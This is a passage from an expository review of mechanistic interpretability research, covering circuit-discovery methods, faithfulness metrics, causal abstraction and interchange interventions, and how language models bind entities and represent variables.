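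Simply taking the highest-scoring edges can leave dead ends, such as an edge from a head that receives nothing from the rest of the circuit. Hanna and colleagues therefore built each circuit backwards from the logits. At each step, they added the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into a node already in the circuit, along with the node it came from. Using absolute scores keeps edges that work against the right answer, which belong in a complete account of the mechanism. Finally, they removed any node that still had no input.

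They measured faithfulness with the ratio defined earlier, (*m* − *b′*)/(*b* − *b′*), where *m* is the circuit's score and the table gives *b* and *b′*. This puts all the tasks on one scale. A greater-than circuit that scores 0.62, for example, has a faithfulness of (0.62 + 0.46)/(0.81 + 0.46), or 0.85. They wanted circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 that used only 1 or 2 per cent of the model's edges. For comparison, they also built circuits from exact patching scores.

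On indirect objects, the circuit from exact patching soon passed 0.8, while both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6. This gap appeared when the loss was the logit difference, but not when it was the KL divergence. On gender bias, the gradient methods did slightly worse than exact patching for circuits of up to 500 edges, but still passed 0.8.

EAP-IG did better than EAP on the other four tasks, by about 0.1 for small greater-than circuits and by at least 0.2 for capitals circuits of every size. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had missed the edge from the input to the first MLP, and many of the heads it chose had no input, so removing dead ends left nothing of its 100- and 200-edge circuits. On hypernyms, EAP-IG with the KL divergence was fully faithful at 2,000 edges, while EAP was only halfway to full faithfulness.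 But the circuits from exact patching did not reach full faithfulness either, so Hanna and colleagues suspect that EAP-IG may have done so well by omitting heads that work against the right answer.

EAP and EAP-IG both made large errors in their estimates. EAP-IG's scores correlated better with the exact ones, at above 0.8 on every task, but its ranking of all the edges was further from the exact ranking than EAP's. Its ranking was closer only among roughly the top 50 edges, which matter most for a small circuit, so its success does not come from better estimates in general.

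### Why overlap is not enough

Until then, researchers had mostly judged these methods by overlap with circuits found by hand. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that included at least 90 per cent of the nodes in Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit. Its faithfulness was zero, while the equivalent circuit for greater-than had a faithfulness of 51 per cent. A circuit can include nearly all the right heads and still not work, because a single missing edge may stop necessary information from reaching them.

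Researchers also use overlap to argue that a model solves two tasks in the same way. To test this inference, Hanna and colleagues added three tasks, for a total of nine: greater-than with prices, greater-than with rising sequences, and naming a country's capital. For each task, they took a circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 and ran it on the other eight, calling the result cross-task faithfulness. They measured overlap as the number of nodes or edges that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either.

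Across all pairs of tasks, cross-task faithfulness correlated with node overlap at 0.86 and with edge overlap at 0.83. Much of this correlation comes from the extremes, where circuits either share almost nothing and fail at each other's tasks or are nearly identical and succeed. Between these extremes, overlap predicted faithfulness poorly. The circuits for hypernyms and for capital to country had a node overlap of 0.58. The hypernym circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit had only 0.2 on hypernyms. The price and sequence versions of greater-than had a similar overlap, 0.64, and their circuits worked well on each other's prompts.

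Overlap as defined here is the same whichever circuit comes first, so it cannot predict a result that depends on direction. Hanna and colleagues also tried recall, the share of one circuit that the other contains, which does depend on direction. Recall made some tasks, including greater-than and hypernyms, look more similar than they were.

High cross-task faithfulness is limited evidence of a shared mechanism. The hypernym circuit was much larger than the others and was moderately faithful on subject–verb agreement and gender bias, probably because it contained many parts those tasks need. For the same reason, the 78 per cent overlap in important heads that Merullo and colleagues found between the indirect-object and colour tasks is only suggestive. Their intervention on the inhibition heads, which changed where the mover heads attended, is better evidence of reuse.

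### Grammar and other abilities

The choice between the two measures affected how Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) answered the question in their title, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* Some neuroscientists think the human brain has a language network separate from the regions for reasoning and world knowledge. Hanna and colleagues looked for a similar division in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used EAP-IG to find circuits for five tasks about the form of language, such as subject–verb agreement and pluralizing invented words, and five that need other abilities, such as greater-than and tracking which box holds an object.

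Edge overlap showed no sign of a language network. The median overlap was 0.15 between two form tasks and 0.11 between a form task and one of the other tasks. The edges shared by all the circuits mostly connected MLPs to each other, and every circuit included every MLP in the model. Removing these shared edges lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10 and left the pattern unchanged, so the shared MLPs did not seem to be hiding a division.

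By contrast, when the researchers grouped tasks by cross-task faithfulness, or how well one task's circuit could perform another task, the five form tasks fell into one cluster. The median between two form tasks was 0.11, compared with 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other between form tasks and the rest. The division was even clearer for circuits made of whole nodes or single neurons. But 0.11 is very low, so a typical form circuit can hardly do another form task. Hanna and colleagues think a better measure would also consider how much each part contributes to each task.

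### How much the score depends on the test

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that faithfulness, which all of this work assumes is a property of the circuit, also depends heavily on how researchers measure it. The paper compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

Wang and colleagues got their figure of 87 per cent for the indirect-object circuit by replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages, except at the token positions where each head was supposed to work. Miller and colleagues got a much higher figure when they replaced individual edges instead. Using values from another prompt instead of averages lowered the figure, and so did ignoring token positions. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100 per cent and others below zero. The version closest to Wang and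 colleagues' hypothesis, with specific edges at specific positions, had a median well over 100 per cent, which means the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

The faithfulness score also depends on whether averaging or division comes first. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Averaging first gives 2/2.5, or 80 per cent. Dividing first for each prompt gives 50 and 200 per cent, which average 125 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gave much higher scores.

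Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that such extremes are mostly harmless, because they tend to occur where the model's behaviour hardly changes between the clean and corrupted prompts. If the model's score changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.5, the ratio is 5,000 per cent, though the two changes differ by only 0.49. This does not fully answer Miller and colleagues' concern, because scores for the middle half of the prompts also spanned up to 50 percentage points.

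Some of these choices have a right answer. Miller and colleagues say that researchers who specify a circuit by its edges should also test it at the level of edges. A less strict test keeps every outgoing edge of any node that has at least one edge in the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that this raised the apparent accuracy of copying circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

Other choices change what counts as part of the circuit. In the compiled model that calculates the share of "x" tokens, one edge carries only the tokens' positions. Replacing its value with one from another prompt therefore changes nothing, while replacing it with zero breaks the model. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task. ACDC had done badly on this model because the answer key was based on replacing values with zero, while the search used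 values from other prompts. When Miller and colleagues used values from other prompts for both, ACDC and edge-based versions of the two older methods all recovered the circuit perfectly.

Researchers who report a faithfulness score therefore need to say what they removed and what they put in its place. Otherwise, the scores of two circuits may differ because they don't measure the same thing.

### A common benchmark

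*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), fixed the prompts, corruptions and metrics so that researchers could compare methods fairly. It covers identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions (ARC), in four language models of up to 8 billion parameters.

They argue that researchers had used "faithfulness" for two aims, finding parts that help with a task and reproducing what the model does. They therefore calculate two scores from the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. The first is the area under the curve, which is higher for circuits that perform the task well. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which penalises any departure from the model, so zero is best. A method whose circuits always had a faithfulness of 1.5 would score 1.5 on the first, which is better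 than a perfect copy of the model, and 0.5 on the second, which is worse.

The table gives the second score for some of the methods. The last column instead gives the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect, for recovering the edges of a known indirect-object circuit. The researchers trained a model to contain this circuit.

| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Llama-3.1, harder science questions | Known circuit (higher is better) |
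|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask over all edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | 0.74 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs, the 2024 version, did best on average over both scores, though not on every task. Exact patching, which EAP and EAP-IG are meant to approximate, had the oddest results. It was the best method for GPT-2 small but did badly on Qwen-2.5, and it recovered the known circuit worse than random scores did. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples because it is slow. It also tests each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when a circuit test removes thousands together. But the learned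 mask evaluates many edges at once and was not the best either, so testing edges alone may not be the whole explanation.

On GPT-2 small, almost every method in the table scores about equally well on the indirect-object task, although Hanna and colleagues had found a clear gap between exact patching and the gradient methods. One likely reason is that the benchmark's scores treat all circuit sizes equally. Half of each score comes from circuits with more than half of the model's edges, which almost any sensible method can make faithful. Small circuits, which a person might hope to understand, barely affect the score.

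### Methods since the benchmark

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on the benchmark. One team dropped edges whose scores changed sign when they resampled the training prompts. This lowered the circuits' distance from the model on indirect objects in GPT-2 small from 0.03 to 0.02, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 the distance was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG. Another team averaged the scores of several methods and raised the area under the curve for indirect objects in GPT-2 small from 1.85 to 2.43, so its circuits reached, on average, more than twice the model's own performance. These circuits do the task well but are incomplete explanations of GPT-2 small, because they omit the parts of the model that lower its performance.

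EAP-IG remains a common choice and is the recommended default in *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit. Wu and colleagues have since refined it. EAP-IG gives the gradient at every step the same weight, as if the value on an edge changed by the same amount each time, while their version weights each gradient by how much the value actually changes. Its circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's and at least as consistent across different samples of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that importance scores vary from prompt to prompt even with exact patching, so better estimates cannot remove all the variation.

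These methods still score components one at a time, which gives misleading results when a model has backup components. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) measured this in the indirect-object circuit. Removing the three main name movers had an effect of only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backup name movers, so the backups looked more important. When the researchers held various later heads at their normal values to stop them from compensating, the effects became 1.16 for the main name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

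Their method, JuntaLearner, learns which heads matter by removing many sets of them, from large to small. They compared it with other methods on five tasks in three models, using scores that give more weight to small circuits. Besides faithfulness, they measured how much removing the circuit lowered performance on the task, and how much that drop exceeded the average drop on other tasks.

| Method | Faithfulness | Damage to the task | Damage beyond that to other tasks |
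|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of each head | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| *Matryoshka attribution* | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

JuntaLearner barely beat exact patching, but it was faster, taking about 15 minutes on the slowest task on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), another learned method, was nearly as faithful but did less well on removal. During training, Matryoshka attribution corrupts everything outside the circuit, as the faithfulness test does, while JuntaLearner corrupts the circuit itself.

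EAP did better than EAP-IG on all three measures, the reverse of what Hanna and colleagues had found. The newer study does not overturn the earlier result, because it ranked only attention heads, used mostly different models and combined results across circuit sizes differently. But the ranking of methods clearly depends on such choices. In a subject–verb agreement example from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, one method's circuits worked even when very small, while another's failed when small and overshot the full model as they grew. Both of the benchmark's scores ranked the second method higher, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own score ranked the first higher.

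A circuit can also be important to a task without being specific to it. In Qwen3-1.7B, removing the heads that EAP-IG ranked highest for a task damaged that task about as much as the strongest methods did, for four of the five tasks. But for three tasks, removing these heads damaged the other tasks even more on average than the task they were chosen for, because many of the same heads ranked highly for several tasks. These heads may do something that much of the model's behaviour needs. If so, it would be a mistake to describe them as steps in a rule for one task.

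## Whether the evidence singles out one circuit and one algorithm

Researchers often start from a faithful circuit and conclude that a model runs a particular algorithm, such as "drop the repeated name". The argument has several steps:

1. On the test prompts, the circuit alone behaves much as the whole model does.
2. The model therefore gets its answers from this circuit and not from some other set of parts.
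3. Parts of the circuit carry the values of the variables in a stated algorithm.
4. Later parts use those values as the algorithm would.
5. No rival algorithm fits as well, so this is the one the model runs.

A faithfulness score supports only the first claim, and the score depends on what the researchers replace the missing parts with. Each later claim can be false even if the earlier ones are true.

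### More than one faithful circuit

Some circuits are faithful without being the mechanism the model uses. In Wang and colleagues' OR example, half of the mechanism was perfectly faithful. Rai and colleagues found single circuits that were faithful to two tasks but mostly joined two separate mechanisms. The boundary between mechanisms can also be gradual. When Rai and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B about objects at different places in a list, the circuits for neighbouring places shared 60 to 76 per cent of their edges, while those for the first and eighth places shared 41 per cent.

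In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests of whether a published circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit has unnecessary parts. They applied the tests to six circuits. Those deliberately built into a model had the expected properties, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

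Passing such tests would still not show that a circuit is the only one that works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own, and 85 got every answer right.

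Each of those circuits also had about 536 possible readings on average. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if activations above 0.5 count as "on", but AND if only those above 1.5 do. Méloux and colleagues required the labels to be consistent from each layer to the next, but this still left more than 45,000 combinations of circuit and reading.

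The median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, and no network had only one. Networks that learned several logic functions at once had fewer, though still many.

These tests were lenient in that XOR has only four possible inputs, so apart from some added noise there were no new cases on which rival circuits might have given different answers. A language model can be tested on far more varied prompts. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why.

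### Causal abstraction

The claim that a network implements an algorithm needs support from interventions that have the effects the algorithm predicts. Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) write the algorithm as a causal model, a small graph of variables, each computed from earlier ones. They then match each variable to a location in the network and test this matching, called an alignment, with interchange interventions.

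An interchange intervention is activation patching with a prediction attached. It needs a base input *b* and a source input *s*. The researchers run the network on *b*, but give location *L* the value it has on *s*. They do the same to the matching variable *V* in the algorithm. If *N* is the network's output and *A* the algorithm's, the alignment requires

*N*(*b*; *L* ← *L*(*s*)) = *A*(*b*; *V* ← *V*(*s*))

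for every pair of inputs.

Suppose we hypothesize that a network adds three numbers by summing the first two at some location, then adding the third. The base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 6. The network normally outputs 6 on the base, but if we replace the value at that location with the one from the source, it should output (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. If it still outputs 6, the location does not affect the sum. If it outputs 15, the location also carries the third number.

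Geiger and colleagues applied the method to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The algorithm compares the two sentences phrase by phrase. A model based on BERT, a language model from Google, got 88 per cent of difficult examples right, while an older type of network got 46 per cent. They tried swaps between all ordered pairs of 1,000 examples and looked for the largest group within which every swap worked. For almost every variable, they found a sizeable group in the BERT model and much smaller ones in the older network.

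They also trained classifiers to read one variable, the relation between two noun phrases, from BERT's activations. The classifiers succeeded at nearly every location, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few. Information can therefore be present at a location without the model using it there.

Because perfect agreement is rare, researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses it to measure how closely an algorithm describes a network. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) similarly averages agreement over chosen inputs and interventions, so a high score applies only to cases like those.

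An average accuracy can also hide a simpler rule. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) examines an alignment for the rule "(*o*₁ and *o*₂) or *o*₃" that has an accuracy of about 0.78. The alignment worked mainly on inputs where *o*₁ and *o*₂ were not both true. On those inputs the rule reduces to *o*₃, so the location may carry only *o*₃, not the result of the full rule.

### Two rival models of the indirect-object task

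Interchange interventions can distinguish two algorithms that always give the same answers on ordinary sentences. One algorithm for the indirect-object task has a variable for the repeated name, and outputs whichever of the first two names is different. Another has a variable for the position where the repeated name first appeared, and outputs the name in the other position. In "Mary and John … John", the first algorithm outputs the name that isn't John and the second outputs the name in the first position, so both output Mary.

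Suppose we align each algorithm's variable with the output of the S-inhibition heads. The base is always "Mary and John … John". The last column repeats the results of Wang and colleagues' patching experiments.

| Source sentence | Deleting the repeated name predicts | Avoiding the marked position predicts | Logit difference in GPT-2 small, Mary minus John |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | John | John | −3.16 |
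| John and Mary … John | Mary | John | −0.99 |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | Mary | 1.77 |

The algorithms give different answers in the last two rows, and on average GPT-2 small's answer matches the position algorithm's both times. Having differences in both directions is useful. The switch to John in the second row, on its own, might only show that the swap disrupted the model.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, ran a test for which the same two algorithms give different predictions. They swapped the whole residual stream at the final word, just after the S-inhibition heads, between prompts that differed only in the order of the first two names. The repeated name is the same in both prompts, so the swap should change nothing if the model uses the deletion algorithm, whereas the answer should always switch if it uses the position algorithm.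 The answer switched in 54.8 per cent of cases, and the average logit difference fell by 123.6 per cent, to below zero.

The position algorithm is therefore closer, but not exact. It predicts that the last swap in the table will change nothing, yet that swap halved the usual logit difference. Counting correct predictions misses this because Mary still has the higher logit. The sum of a position signal and a weaker name signal does better than either algorithm, and it closely fitted Wang and colleagues' results. Researchers can use interchange interventions only to choose among algorithms that someone has thought to test.

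### Causal scrubbing

In causal scrubbing (Chan and colleagues, 2022), researchers state which inputs should be equivalent for each part of the network. They then replace every part's activations at once, each with activations from an equivalent input, and predict that the model will perform as well as before.

Under the position algorithm, the S-inhibition heads send only the position of the repeated name. Swapping their output between sentences such as "Mary and John … John" and "Alice and Tom … Tom" should therefore have no effect, because the repeated name came second in both. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, such swaps lowered the logit difference by almost a third, so the heads also send information that the position algorithm omits.

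A hypothesis that claims less is more likely to pass scrubbing. One under which no two inputs are equivalent always passes, because it allows no replacements. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar point about causal abstraction. It defines an interpretation of a circuit as an abstraction whose output stays within a set distance of the circuit's output. By this definition, every circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. A good score is more informative when the algorithm is much simpler than the circuit.

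### Searching for a variable's location

Both tests require researchers to say where a variable is, which is difficult when a network spreads it over many neurons. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and others developed, learns the location. It rotates the activations into new coordinates and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until swapping a few of those coordinates gives the outputs the algorithm predicts. With a single coordinate, the search looks for one direction *v* of length 1. If *a* is the activation on the base input and *a′* the activation on the source, the patched activation is

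*a* + (*v* · *a′* − *v* · *a*)*v*.

This changes the activation only along *v*.

Makelov and colleagues used the method to look for the position variable in GPT-2 small. Swapping along one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 switched the answer in 74.8 per cent of cases, more than swapping the whole stream did. They tested the direction on new names, objects and sentence templates. The name movers' attention was most sensitive to a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. These results are good evidence that the model uses a position variable here.

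*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) reports another experiment, in which interchange accuracies were around 85 per cent for a simple reasoning task in the language model Alpaca, even on inputs unlike those used in the search.

### Directions that only seem causal

In the same search, Makelov and colleagues also found a direction inside MLP 8, a layer that Wang and colleagues had not found to matter much. Swapping activations along that direction alone lowered the average logit difference by 46.7 per cent, but swapping the MLP's entire activation raised it by 8 per cent.

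They explain this with a toy network that outputs whatever number it receives. For input *x*, its three hidden units are (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third passes the number to the output.

With base input 1 and source input 5, swapping along a direction that mixes the first two units equally changes the hidden units to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping the third unit would also give 5, but this swap leaves that unit unchanged. The difference in the first unit between the two inputs activates the second unit, which is otherwise always inactive.

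To check for this in GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the MLP direction that cannot affect the layer's output. This reduced the fall in logit difference from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent. In a similar check on the residual-stream direction, they removed the part that does not affect the name movers' queries, which reduced the direction's effect only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent. Even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, they could find a direction with a stronger effect than the original.

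Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue that a genuine representation may well lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so the check can reject it. In the toy network, removing the ineffective part of the third unit's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the third unit's direction seems to fail the check even though it carries the number.

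This calculation leaves the shortened direction at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescaled theirs to length 1. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the failure worse, but in this network it restores the full output of 5. Rescaling also restores the full output for the misleading direction, because only one direction in the toy network can affect the output and the check reduces both candidates to it. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the check works.

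Wu and colleagues also object that swaps along the MLP direction switched the answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, so the search had found nothing. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the logit difference, because several components usually contribute to an answer, and one may matter even if changing it alone does not switch the answer. The experiment with random weights is harder to dismiss, because a direction that works in a randomised layer is not evidence of what the trained layer had learned.

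### When the map does the work

Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations. This assumes that the network represents a variable along straight directions, which causal abstraction itself does not require. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that does the task. The main assumptions are that the hidden layers lose no information about the input and that some activation in each layer can produce every output.

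A sufficiently complicated map can compute the answer itself. If an activation identifies the whole sentence, the map can recover the sentence, compute the algorithm's variable and output a new activation that produces the required word. The network then only has to supply the original activation and convert the new one into the word.

Sutter and colleagues also tested this on the indirect-object task, with an algorithm much like the position algorithm above. With a reversible neural network of up to eight layers as the map, they reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, which could not do the task and so had no method for the algorithm to describe. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model.

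Restricting the maps therefore helps, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that linear maps can also create a variable. Its first example is an algorithm that no competent English model should use, in which a man takes "is" and a woman takes "are".

In a simplified version, one coordinate, *g*, is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Another, *n*, is −1 for both words and makes the model write a plural verb when it is above 0. The model does not use *g* to choose the verb. A linear map can describe the same activations by *g* and *n* − 2*g*, but then changing *g* while holding *n* − 2*g* fixed also changes *n*. A swap that changes *g* from −1 to 1 and holds *n* − 2*g* at 1 raises *n* from −1 to 3, which makes the verb plural.

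The other example looks like a real discovery. The MIB benchmark had proposed that a model might add two-digit numbers using a variable for the carried 1. If so, replacing the variable's value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searching with rotations alone did not find such a variable in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a linear transformation of just two coordinates after the rotation did, and the result also held on new sums.

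But removing those two coordinates lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random pairs left it at 99.12 per cent on average. The same kind of map could also use the carry to change answers by amounts other than 10, which carrying would not explain. The successful swap was therefore not enough to establish that the model has a carry variable. These results do not rule one out, because other components may have compensated for the removal, and the model might represent the carry in some non-linear way.

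### What could narrow the choice

One response is to require generalisation to new inputs. The non-linear maps for the indirect-object task failed when the test sentences used names not in the training sentences. The position direction in GPT-2 small passed a similar test. But the carry variable also worked on new sums, so testing on new inputs can reveal that a map has memorised its examples, but it doesn't catch every false link.

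Researchers can also check a variable in more than one way. In Sutter and colleagues' genuine example, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, the direction that separates the singular prompts from the plural ones also changes the verb. For the false variables, the direction that separated the prompts was at right angles to the one that changed the output. Researchers can also remove a supposed variable to see whether the model depends on it, or test whether the components that should write and read it do so. Makelov and colleagues tested the position direction in this last way and found that the S-inhibition heads write to it.

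*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where each variable is. Méloux and colleagues tested just two candidate algorithms on their XOR network and found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each algorithm. Choosing the simplest alignment did not single one out, because several were equally simple.

A stricter approach is to prove a claim for every input in a stated set. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) does this for a circuit that closes quotation marks, using a set of 1,280 prompts. But the proof required modifying the model, so it does not cover the original. On a similar task with brackets, small circuits were repeatedly almost right on new prompts, and an exact one needed all 144 attention heads. Even a complete proof that the outputs match would not show which of several equivalent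 algorithms produced them.

Accepting several descriptions of the same network may be reasonable. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. They suggest that researchers who mainly want to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. Wu and colleagues note that computing *x* − *x* + *x* copies the input in two ways, so more than one account of a network can be correct.

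That defence does not cover algorithms that predict different results for the same intervention, as "delete the repeated name" and "avoid the marked position" do when the names swap places. The results from GPT-2 small favour the position algorithm. The difference also matters for a symbolic reading, because a position variable could work with any pair of names, while a variable that holds the repeated name has to represent each name it might contain.

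## Variables, pointers and roles inside language models

In the indirect-object circuit, the position signal is the closest thing to a variable, but it partly depends on the word "and". A symbolic reading requires representations that work the same way whatever their content, can attach to different values, and can be reused by the model. Since 2023, several groups have looked directly for such representations, mostly in larger models and on tasks where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

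### Labels that tie words together

If a prompt says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, a model must keep track of which person goes with which country to say where Bob lives. It can't have stored these pairings in its weights, because they appear only in the prompt. Feng and Steinhardt found in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) that Meta's LLaMA-30b gives both members of a pair the same label, which they call a binding ID. When asked about Bob, the model retrieves the country that shares his label.

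On their account, the model simply adds the label to the word. The activation for country *a* in pair *k* is

*f*(*a*) + *b*(*k*),

where *f*(*a*) represents the country and *b*(*k*) the label. A similar sum holds for names. If this is right, researchers should be able to change a label without touching the country. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations of first countries and second countries over many prompts and took the difference between the averages, which should leave only *b*(2) − *b*(1). They then added this difference to the activation for France and subtracted it from the one for Thailand. The model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

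Accuracy against the original pairing fell from 99 per cent to 0 for the first name and from 100 per cent to 3 for the second. Switching the names' labels instead had the same effect. When the researchers switched both the names' and the countries' labels, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97 per cent. Using random vectors in place of the label difference had almost no effect.

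The labels also do more than record positions in the text. Feng and Steinhardt altered the model's position information so that the two names, or the two countries, appeared to trade places, and the answers hardly changed. Labels taken from one task worked in others, and so did weighted mixtures of labels. Every sufficiently large model they tried in the LLaMA and Pythia families used binding IDs. But they also found a question-answering task for which the model used a different mechanism, so language models have more than one way to bind.

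### Pointers, addresses and payloads

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced a longer chain of bindings in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. The model seems to number the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance. It then answers using what the researchers call lookbacks, in which it copies one piece of information to two places. The earlier copy is an address, stored next to the content to be retrieved (the payload), and the later copy is a pointer. An attention head at the pointer finds the matching address and retrieves the payload.

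A swap between two stories separates the pointer from the payload. In simplified form, the stories are:

- **Original:** Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Asked about Carla and the cup, the model answers "coffee".
- **Source:** Carla fills a cup with tea, then Bob fills a bottle with something else. Asked the same question, the model answers "tea".

The researchers ran the original story but replaced the residual stream at the last token, a colon, with its value from the source story. If the stream already holds the answer, the model should output "tea". If it holds only a pointer to the first drink, the model should use the pointer to retrieve "beer" from the original story, which is not the right answer to either story. When they made the swap at any layer from 34 to 52, the model output "beer". After layer 56 it output "tea", in all 80 pairs of stories.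 A swap that disrupted the model or copied over a finished answer would not produce "beer", so the "beer" outputs are strong evidence for a pointer.

Before this step, the model must identify which drink to point to. Prakash and colleagues found that each drink's position also stores the order numbers of its character and container. The model uses the order numbers of the character and container in the question as pointers to these stored numbers, and retrieves the drink's own order number as the payload. That number then becomes the pointer for the second lookback. A computer program does much the same when it reads a value from memory and uses it as the address for its next read.

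With only two characters, though, every pointer means "first" or "second". *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks and found that pointing by position works well near the start or end of a text but blurs in the middle. The models compensate with two sharper mechanisms, a lexical one that finds an item by the word it is bound to, and a reflexive one that points to the item itself. Similarly, GPT-2 small could pick out the first or last object in a list more easily than the ones between. A program's pointers do not blur in the middle of a list, but a program could reasonably look something up by name. The mixture therefore counts against a purely positional account more than against variables in general.

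### Rules over random words

To follow a symbolic rule, a model must bind values and also apply the rule to values it has never seen together. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B much the same task that Marcus gave infants. Each prompt had two complete examples of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and a third with its last word missing. The researchers picked the words at random from the English tokens in the model's vocabulary. The model completed the third example correctly 95 per cent of the time.

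The researchers built pairs of prompts to find where the model represents A and B themselves, rather than the words that fill them. The table shows the expected result of replacing the activations at the end of prompt 1 with those at the end of prompt 2. The words are invented.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Result if the activations carry a variable | Result if they carry a word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
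| Same answer, different rule | cat dog cat, sun pen sun, map key … (map) | dog cat cat, pen sun sun, key map … (map) | key | map |
| Same rule, different answer | cat dog cat, sun pen sun, map key … (map) | cat dog cat, sun pen sun, key map … (key) | map | key |

In the first row, both prompts call for "map", but in prompt 1 it fills A and in prompt 2 it fills B. Activations that carry "B" from prompt 2 would make the model answer prompt 1 with whatever fills B there, which is "key". The second row reverses the test. The researchers scored each component by how much the swap shifted the logits towards the predicted new answer, and found three groups of attention heads:

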